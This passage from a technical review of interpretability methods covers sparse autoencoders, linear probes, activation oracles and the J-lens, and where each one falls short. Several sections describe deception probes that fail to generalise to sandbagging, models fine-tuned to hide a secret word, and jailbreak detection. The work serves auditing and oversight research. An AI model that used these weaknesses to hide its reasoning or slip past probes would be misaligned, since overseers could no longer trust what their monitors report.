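A short calculation shows what this objective neglects. Take a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, and which is active on a fraction p of tokens with strength a. Without an entry for it, the error on those tokens is a². With an entry set to z, the cost is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. Averaged over all tokens, adding the entry therefore reduces the loss by

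p (a − λ/2)² if a > λ/2, and by 0 otherwise

For λ = 1, three invented features give:

| Active on | Strength a | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100 | 2 | 0.0225 |
| 1 token in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.00009 |
| 1 token in 10 | 0.4 | 0 |

The rare feature is five times as strong as the first one, but including it reduces the loss only about 1/250 as much, so a dictionary of limited size will leave it out. A larger dictionary, trained on enough text that contains the feature, may include it. The weak feature is a structural blind spot because, at this λ, adding it would not reduce the loss regardless of the amount of data or the size of the dictionary. The formula also does not account for what a feature does, so a weak signal that determines whether a model refuses a request reduces the loss no more than a useless signal with the same p and a.

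Penalising the number of active entries can leave a few entries active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these often seem to have no clear meaning. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in a 2025 research update that this penalty depends only on how often entries are active on average, so a few can be active very often if many others are hardly ever active.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. The activations had 100 dimensions and were built from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Some directions were active on 6 percent of samples and others on only 3 in a million. Four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 entries, all explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true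 directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active entries per sample, recovered 43 percent.

Rarity wasn't the only cause, because the other kinds still recovered almost none of the directions when all were equally common, while the fourth kind recovered 99.9 percent. The others had apparently learned different directions that rebuilt the data reasonably well. The test is harsher than a real model in one respect, because the artificial features interfere with each other more. Random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 with each other in 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions.

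The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. One baseline fixed the dictionary directions at random values, another kept them close to their random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder at random values. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on the usual measures. The baselines scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe the entries, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for classification with a few entries, and 0.73 and 0.72 for targeted edits. A clear description of an entry is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction. The result doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing, because the baselines still trained their other parts.

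### The part that larger dictionaries do not rebuild

SAEs also leave a remainder, h − ĥ, which is the part of the activation they fail to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined it in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. (Their "dark matter" is this remainder, whereas the dark space depends on W_U.) A linear map from the activation predicted about half of the remainder's variance. A separate linear fit predicted most of the variation in the remainder's size, often more than 90 percent.

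If a dictionary lacks a feature, the feature's whole contribution ends up in the remainder. A linear map can predict that contribution fairly well as long as other features don't interfere much, so the linearly predictable half of the remainder probably includes many features that a larger SAE would learn. In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, the other half stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew by more than an order of magnitude. New SAEs trained on this half reconstructed it less well and produced features that were harder to interpret.

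Choosing the active dictionary entries more carefully for each activation barely reduced this part, so the encoder's mistakes explain little of it. It may be dense structure that no small set of directions can reconstruct. Leaving it out worsened the model's next-word predictions about as much as its size would suggest. Larger SAEs mostly described the same passages badly as smaller ones did, so an auditor can't assume that a bigger dictionary will fill in what is missing there.

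### Features that need more than one direction

Some features take up a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Roughly, day number k has the representation

cos(2πk/7) u + sin(2πk/7) v

where u and v are perpendicular directions. Moving forward by two days is then a rotation, and the paper found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle for this kind of arithmetic.

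An SAE can rebuild the circle with seven entries, one for each day. But a researcher who sees only that the Tuesday entry is active can't tell that Wednesday comes next. The researcher has to find the order by comparing the angles between the seven dictionary directions, where neighbouring directions are about 51 degrees apart. The paper used SAEs to find these circles, so the dictionary can preserve the arrangement even though a list of active entries omits it.

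A continuous circle would be harder to describe, since points between Tuesday and Wednesday could mean something like Tuesday evening. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for such points in Llama-3.1-8B by moving a weekday's representation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between, so the model seems to treat the circle as seven separate states.

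They also looked for text that would fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Mentioning a time of day moved the representation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday also left the gaps empty. Pushing the representation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. The model stored clock time mainly in a direction nearly perpendicular to the weekday plane, and pushing along that kind of direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. Seven entries, one for each weekday, therefore lose less information about weekdays than the circle suggests. This may not carry over to quantities such as position or colour, which vary continuously and don't come with seven ready-made words.

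### SAEs against plain probes

If SAE entries corresponded to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on a few of them should do well where an ordinary probe picks up accidental patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on the activations, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 entries that differed most between the two classes. For each dataset, they picked the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

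With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

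Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one safety task, detecting harmful requests despite jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). A plain linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes that used several features did well on familiar jailbreaks but worse on new ones.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It scored less than 0.001 lower than a probe on the original activations when tested on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chats reduced the gap on new requests only to 0.039. The SAE had therefore removed information about harmful intent that the probe needed to generalise. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

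A probe has an advantage in these comparisons because researchers choose the concept it is trained to detect, and they can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. SAE entries also revealed a flaw in the DeepMind data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect question marks. The team corrected the data before training the plain probe, and the correction probably improved the probe's results. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods.

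The random baselines from 2026 make these results less surprising. An SAE could score well on the usual measures without having found the model's own features, so good scores gave little reason to expect SAEs to outperform probes. Dictionaries can still be useful alongside a probe, as in the experiment described earlier, which split a truth probe into SAE features to find the ones that affected the model's answers.

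### Why not allow any function?

Every basis so far consists of fixed directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a more flexible reader instead causes problems of its own.

A common test of whether a model follows a particular algorithm first applies a reversible map φ to an activation and assigns some of the resulting coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. It then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, applies φ⁻¹, and lets the model finish. The model passes if its output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement. Researchers usually restrict φ to a linear map, such as a rotation.

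Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, some φ gives a perfect score. The theorem assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different activations and that every layer can produce every output. Under those conditions, φ can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, assigns whatever value the algorithm requires, and after a replacement returns an activation that leads to the required output, so a perfect score reveals nothing about how the network works.

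The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the paper also includes an experiment. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should answer "Juana". The algorithm being tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible neural network as φ, the score on held-out examples reached 100 percent on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the trained model, and their scores rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

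A wider family of readers therefore reduces misses but increases false positives. Even linear readers can produce false positives, because a linear classifier in d dimensions can reproduce every yes-or-no labelling of up to d + 1 points in general position, which is 5,121 points for Qwen3.6-27B. With fewer examples than that, a good fit to the training data is not evidence that the activations encode the label, so the classifier has to be tested on new examples.

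How much linear readers miss depends on how often models store information non-linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because most searches have used linear tools.

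Running a flexible reader on an untrained copy of the model is a useful check. If the reader does equally well there, its score gives no evidence of anything the model learned. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, an eight-layer map φ worked almost perfectly from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later.

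## What do probes and models trained to describe activations miss?

Lenses take their vocabulary from the model, and an SAE learns its dictionary from the activations. For a probe, people supply the target. They collect examples, label each one 1 or 0, and fit a direction w and a constant b so that

P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

is high for the examples labelled 1 and low for the others, where σ is the logistic function. Verbalizers also learn from examples, but their targets are texts instead of labels.

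### A probe reports on one label

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to flag which of 400 short medical cases needed action. Physicians had judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict the physicians' labels from activations averaged over the input. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

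The model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards. An auditor might want to predict which ones it will miss, but that is a different label with a different direction. The direction from the average missed hazard to the average flagged one had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases. The first direction separated flagged hazards from missed ones with an AUROC of 0.81, which is probably an overestimate because the same cases defined the direction. An excellent hazard probe is therefore at best a partial guide to which hazards the model will miss.

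### Learning something that accompanies the label

A probe can also do well by detecting something that merely correlates with the label. In this constructed example, deceptive answers raise a deception feature g by 1 on average. In the training data they also raise a surface cue s by 2 on average, perhaps because all the lies come from role-play and have a theatrical tone. Within each class, g and s are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. With unlimited data, logistic regression weights each feature by the difference between its class means, so the probe's score is g + 2s plus a constant. The score has a standard deviation of √5 within each class, so its AUROC is Φ(d/√10), where d is the difference in mean score between deceptive and honest answers and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

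| Setting | Shift in g + 2s | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of g alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| New setting, cue unrelated to deception | 1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The probe performs better than g on the training data but worse wherever the cue is missing. Training on more role-play examples would only produce the same weights of 1 and 2.

Something similar seems to happen with real deception probes. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.87 on a dataset about confirming an insider trade, 0.71 on one about reporting an insider trade, and 0.61 on one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). The signal was present in all three, because probes trained directly on them scored between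 0.87 and 0.95, even when restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations vary most.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for a subset of those 100 directions that would transfer. They always fitted the probe's weights on role-play, but chose the directions in different ways. In one version, a language model read the examples at both ends of each direction and judged whether the contrast was likely to generalise. In another, they searched for directions using labelled examples from the new setting.

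| Directions available to the probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 19 chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| About 15 chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.93 | 0.83 |

The directions that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set. So the role-play data contained a usable deception signal, but the trained probe gave more weight to other directions. The last row is an upper bound, because an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception has no labels for it. The study covers one model and one training dataset.

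Some probes transfer much better, but on easier tests. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on lies about science or history. AUROC reached 1.000 at intermediate layers. However, the lies shared a template across subjects, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that activation probes also struggle with long inputs and conversations of several turns.

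### What control tasks catch

Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks with random labels, an idea that goes back to Hewitt and Liang in 2019. As Yoo and Skapars summarise it, Hewitt and Liang warned that a probe may learn the task itself or exploit surface cues. If the same kind of probe does nearly as well on random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy reflects the probe's ability to learn the task more than what the model represents.

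A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B's 3,584-dimensional activations could probably fit any labelling of the 400 medical cases, but Basu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each probe on cases left out of its training. If each case were labelled at random, the probe's AUROC on those left-out cases would be about 0.5.

But this kind of control task doesn't rule out that a probe is detecting a cue correlated with the property. Randomising the labels breaks their connection to both, so a probe that relies entirely on the cue also passes.

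In the medical data, the source of a case is an obvious cue to whether it is a hazard. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of them were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazards. A classifier using only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe must have used more than the source, since its overall score implies an AUROC of at least about 0.92 within the physician's cases.

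The wording of the input is harder to rule out as an explanation for the probe's score. The probe on the first layer already scored 0.96, and activations there contain little beyond the identity of the words. A probe that averages over the whole input can add up alarming words without the model combining them first. The small improvement to 0.98 at layer 23 may reflect the model's own assessment of the patient, but most of the score doesn't require one.

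### Reading what the model does not use

Basu and colleagues describe their result as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour, but this compares two different quantities, the probe's AUROC (98 percent) and the share of hazards the model flagged (45 percent). Comparing accuracy with accuracy gives a much smaller gap, with 96 percent for the probe and 70 percent for the model. The 45 percent is also partly an artefact of keyword matching, which missed answers such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better matching rule raised it to 73 percent.

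The researchers also tried to make the model act on what the probe could read. They trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to the levels typical of flagged hazards. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. They then pushed activations along the direction from missed to flagged hazards. A weak push corrected 5 misses and disrupted 5 correct answers, while a push in a random direction corrected 7 and disrupted 7. A push ten times as strong corrected 19 and disrupted 4, leaving 76 percent of the misses uncorrected.

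The experiment shows that an excellent probe score gives little help in finding an edit that works, but it doesn't show that the model ignores its hazard information. The push changed only the last token, whereas the probe had read an average over the entire input, and nobody pushed along the probe's own direction. The SAE had about 1,455 active entries per token, so changing 20 of them may have been a small edit.

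A logit lens would have missed the hazards. Even in the cases the model flagged, words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" ranked 13,380th on average at the last layer.

### How a verbalizer takes in an activation

Activation oracles let the user ask any question, so nobody has to choose a label in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to read. The prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, one for each activation v that the oracle should read. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds v to the residual stream h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

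h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This step discards the activation's length, so the oracle gets the same input for v and 10v. This may not matter much for ordinary activations, because a model's own layers also rescale their inputs. But Karvonen and colleagues also give oracles the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The length of that difference measures how much fine-tuning changed the activations, so the oracle can't distinguish a large change from a tiny one in the same direction.

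The oracle trains on about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about instructions that the model received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, for instance whether it is positive. The rest ask for the words just before or after the activations. Training minimises

−log P(y | q, v)

averaged over the examples, where q is the question and y is the reference answer. Suppose v contains nothing relevant to q. The lowest possible loss then comes from giving each answer the probability with which it follows such questions in the training data. In other words, a perfectly trained oracle guesses, and it guesses in the same fluent style as when it has read something. It would express doubt only if the reference answers did. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

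Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the question-answering target with reconstruction. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z of under 500 tokens. A second model, AR, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces

E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

so the text earns a reward for whatever helps the second model to rebuild h. Nothing in this formula requires readable English. The researchers therefore start both models on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far in style. Reconstruction explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance after this first stage and 60 to 80 percent at the end. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the figure only slightly, so the two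 models don't seem to be communicating in a private code.

Like the SAE objective, this one neglects content that accounts for little of the variance. The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, presumably because a false detail on the right theme still helps the second model approximate the activation. Deleting false claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

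### Passing the test without the activations

A verbalizer can answer from what it learned in training, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the information came from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using a common benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer given Llama 3.1 8B's activations answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, and so did the ordinary model given only the original text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave better results, at 68 percent against 61.

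A verbalizer could reach such scores by reconstructing the input text from the activations and then answering with what it learned in training. To show that this is feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text and gave its output to an ordinary language model. This two-step method did about as well as the verbalizer on most of the tasks.

They then fine-tuned the target model on biographies of invented people, with invented favourite foods, sports and so on, so that it learned facts the verbalizer had not. When they asked verbalizers about these people, accuracy was zero, even if they had first trained the verbalizer on similar biographies. A linear probe got 25 percent right, where chance was 10 percent, so the activations did contain some of the information. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, since it only had to choose among at most ten labels while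 the verbalizer had to produce the invented word.

Another version shuffled real foods and sports among the people so that they no longer matched the stereotypes attached to the names. The verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes more closely than they matched what the target model had learned.

Broader training helps. In their own version of the shuffled test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. They also tested models that give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Since the word appears nowhere in the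 text, the oracle must have got some information from the activations, although it usually missed the word.

An oracle can detect something that its final answer doesn't show. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which looks like guessing, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83.

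### Oracles that stop naming a concept

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might reasonably train an oracle on that model's own activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* tests this with versions of Qwen3-8B that each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some of these models give hints while avoiding the word, and others refuse to help. For each word, the researchers trained an oracle on activations from a model hiding it, then compared these oracles with a base oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen3-8B.

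With the hint-giving models, the base oracle named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71 percent of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret did so only 35 percent of the time. The differences were smaller for the models that refuse, which were difficult for every oracle.

The deficit follows the word. The researchers trained one model to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and recorded the probability that each oracle gave to each word when the model was giving hints:

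| Oracle trained on | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| A model hiding "leaf" | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| A model hiding "moon" | 0.07 | 0.14 |

According to the paper's training details, every oracle started as plain Qwen3-8B rather than from the other model's weights, so it did not inherit that model's habit of hiding the secret. The training target is a likelier explanation. All the oracles learned from the same questions and answers, none of which concerned the secret. If every activation contains a trace of "leaf" and no correct answer depends on it, an oracle does best by learning to ignore that trace.

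The oracle still represented the word internally. On hint prompts, a linear probe on the leaf oracle's activations at layer 33 (of 36) was 93 percent accurate at identifying which of the five words the other model was hiding, about as accurate as in the base oracle. But a logit lens at the same layer gave "leaf" a median rank of 8,788, compared with 3 in the base oracle.

The objections above apply to this probe. It averaged over the tokens of the oracle's answer, so a consistent wrong answer, such as "tree" for leaf, would help it identify the word. Its training and test data also came from the same fine-tuned models, so it may have identified the model instead of the word. The base oracle's success is better evidence that the activations already contained the information.

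Fine-tuning had left the original weights unchanged and added a separate update to each layer. To locate the failure, the researchers switched off this update in six layers at a time and measured the probability of the hidden word. A value of 1 in the table means no change from the intact oracle.

| Layers without the update | Probability of the hidden word, relative to the intact oracle (range over five oracles) |
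|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–11 | 0.54–0.69 |
| 12–17 | 1.17–2.71 |
| 18–23 | 1.53–2.97 |
| 24–29 | 1.06–1.45 |
| 30–35 | 0.77–1.07 |

The early updates are evidently necessary for reading activations. Removing the update in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the hidden word from 0.14 to 0.29 for "leaf" and from 0.25 to 0.73 for "flag". So the information reaches the middle of the oracle, and the fine-tuning changes there make the oracle less likely to turn it into the word. But the researchers tested each oracle only on its own word. Removing these updates might also improve its reading of other words, in which case they would explain a general weakness rather than a specific difficulty with its own word.

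### Unlabelled concepts and unread activations

When researchers can supply labels, a probe is usually the better choice. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, but the oracles never clearly beat simple linear probes. A probe's errors are also easier to measure, at least on data like its training data.

Verbalizers are more useful for concepts that nobody has thought to label. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbalizer on one such conversation, and its descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an oracle, let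 alone the right label for a probe.

They also trust such unprompted descriptions more than answers to questions. Asking an oracle whether the user is Russian suggests an answer, and the oracle can say yes without using any information from the activations.

Asking an oracle the same question several times can filter out some invented answers. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 47 to 94 percent, but only 19 percent of the questions were left. This works when an oracle's guesses vary. In the hidden-word study, one oracle was given activations from a model that was hiding the word "moon" while producing neutral text such as "I understand." On average the oracle put 85 percent of its probability on its top answer and almost none on "moon", so most of its samples would have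 agreed on a wrong word and repeated sampling would not have exposed the error.

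## How much computation lies outside the lens's view, and what does it do?

Of the tools described so far, the J-lens offers the best chance to measure what a readout misses. Anthropic's researchers split Claude's activations into a part that the lens can express in a few tokens and a remainder, then tested what each part does. The remainder is much larger, but a small part of a vector can produce most of the vector's effect.

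### The size of the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space as the set of activations that a short sum of the lens's token directions, v_1 to v_k, can produce:

h_J = c_1 v_1 + … + c_k v_k, where no c_i is negative

An activation in the J-space is a weighted sum of the directions for any k tokens, where k is usually 25 or less. Unlike the dark space, the J-space is not a subspace, because the sum of two such activations may need 2k directions. To split an activation h, the researchers use a greedy algorithm that adds one direction at a time and adjusts the coefficients to bring the weighted sum, h_J, close to h. The remainder is h − h_J.

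The best directions from a large set will explain part of any vector, even when the set is random. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen3.6-27B, the best 25 of 248,320 random directions would explain 7 or 8 percent of an unrelated vector's squared length. The researchers therefore stop adding J-lens directions when another one would improve the fit less than another random direction would. They reach that point almost immediately in the first third of Claude's layers, and typically after about 25 directions in the middle layers, where the resulting sum explains at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than the random control does.

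Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, object to the figure of 25. They note that human working memory usually holds three or four items, and they suspect that several of the 25 tokens often describe one idea. Their objection appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited.

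Anthropic's researchers then had Claude read lists of 80 words. They counted a word as present if it was in the J-lens's top 25 at any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those Claude had read were present at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. Claude had apparently represented the category, which appeared in the lens as many of its members.

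The count may also be too low. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, point out that the count leaves out active concepts that have no token.

### Small in variance, large in effect

To compare the two parts, the researchers first built a vector for each concept. They recorded Claude's activation just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the two parts using 16 J-lens directions. The J-space part had a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, since variance is proportional to the square of length.

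In the first test, Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers tried to replace the item it had chosen with another, using either the J-lens directions of the two words or one part of the two concept vectors. A swap succeeded if the new item reached Claude's top five answers.

A second test used 90 two-step questions with an unstated intermediate concept, such as China. The researchers built each concept's vector without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept through different clues. The J-space part of each vector, now a sum of 25 directions, accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance. A swap from China to France succeeded if Claude's top answer became the one for France.

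| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions of the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The last row is a control. Swapping the remainder might work because later layers detect the new concept and write it into the J-space. To block this route, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, which removed almost all of the remainder's effect.

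Variance is a poor measure of a direction's importance. It shows how much activations vary along that direction, but later layers may respond more strongly to a direction with less variance.

The gap between 59 and 5 percent somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers scaled every change in the naming test to the same length, which enlarged the J-space part nearly four times relative to the remainder. But size doesn't explain the whole difference. In a related experiment, they added a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an implanted thought. Adding the J-space part produced a correct report almost as often as adding the plain J-lens direction. Adding the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

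### How much of this follows from the definition?

When researchers define a space by its effects on words, that space is bound to look important for producing words. A short calculation shows how large this bias is.

Once the algorithm has fitted its coefficients as well as possible, the remainder r is perpendicular to every direction in the sum. Suppose the sum for the rugby vector includes v, the J-lens direction of the token "rugby". Then

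v·r = 0

Normalization aside, v·r is also the average effect of a small step r on the score of "rugby". The remainder therefore has no average effect on that score, so the researchers could have predicted that it would rarely make Claude say "rugby". The experiment could still have turned out differently, because it used large steps on particular prompts, where the effect may differ greatly from the average. Even so, the 5 percent result is much weaker evidence for a special reporting system than it first appears.

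The control has a similar problem in the naming test, where the researchers held the coordinates fixed at every layer. Near the output, the J-lens direction for "rugby" is almost the same as the word's row of W_U, so fixing that coordinate largely fixes the word's score. No change to the remainder could then have made Claude say "rugby" by any route.

The two-step questions are a better test because, although the J-lens direction for "France" promotes the word "France", its definition doesn't guarantee that a later layer will use it to look up a capital. The control is also more informative here because it fixes the tokens that describe the intermediate concept, which may not include the answer. The fall from 28 to 6 percent suggests that the remainder contains usable information about the country, and that later layers mostly put this information into the J-space before using it for the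 answer.

The swaps might instead have succeeded because the direction for "France" already contains some of "Paris", so that swapping it just inserts the new answer. To test this, the researchers swapped the answers' own directions at various depths. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers, as one would expect if Claude computes the answer from those concepts.

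Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who wrote the invited review discussed earlier, finds this convincing for Claude. But the collection by Dehaene and colleagues also describes a replication on Qwen3.6-27B in which the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some prompts.

### What Claude can do without its strongest J-space content

If the J-space holds the intermediate results of reasoning, removing it should damage some abilities and spare others. The researchers tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with fourteen tasks. At each token position, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions across a band of layers, using bands of three different widths. They kept the directions for Claude's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those could simply stop it from answering.

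| Effect of the removal | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near normal, even with the heaviest removal | Multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-step questions, translation, summarization, trivia, completing analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |

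The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. Claude's score fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers attribute this to the written steps storing results that Claude would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. If so, an auditor can find at least some of those results by reading the text.

The researchers conclude that Claude can parse text, classify it and extract parts of it with the J-space suppressed. That may well be right, but most of the tasks Claude could still do also ask for a short answer from a limited set. Trivia and multiple-choice exams both draw on stored facts, yet only the trivia score collapsed, perhaps because recognising the right answer is easier than producing it.

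The rule that spares likely next words probably also helped Claude with the classification tasks. When Claude has decided that a film review is positive, "positive" is both its conclusion and its next word, so the removal leaves the direction for "positive" alone at the final position. A summary depends on a topic that Claude must track for many words without naming it, and the rule does not protect that topic. The removal was also incomplete, since it took out at most ten directions and about 25 are typically active. So a normal score doesn't prove that Claude did the whole task outside the J-space.

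The same removal changed Claude's predictions much less on ordinary documents than on multi-step questions. The predictions that changed often depended on something Claude had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Claude still wrote fluently, but its continuations became more generic.

### Properties that Claude uses without naming them

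A paired-question experiment shows more directly what the lens misses. Claude read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word, which required using some property of the text, such as its tense, or to name that property.

In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. Claude predicted "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens's top ten anywhere in the passage. When Claude was asked which part of speech would come next, words meaning "adjective" appeared at three positions. Likewise, "past" appeared only when Claude was asked when the events took place, although Claude also needed the past tense to continue the text. In one of four other examples, Claude continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", while the name of the dialect was absent or nearly absent from the lens's output.

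These are single examples, and a missing label is not conclusive, because other tokens, such as "was" and "had", might represent the past tense without the word "past". To address this objection, a second experiment used linear probes for the property itself, after removing each probe's J-space part. It covered programming language, tense, part of speech and capitalization, with 24 texts for each.

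In one example, Claude read a piece of JavaScript after being told to imagine it was Python. The instruction raised "python" in the J-lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Real Python code moved the probe much further. Across the four properties, real examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

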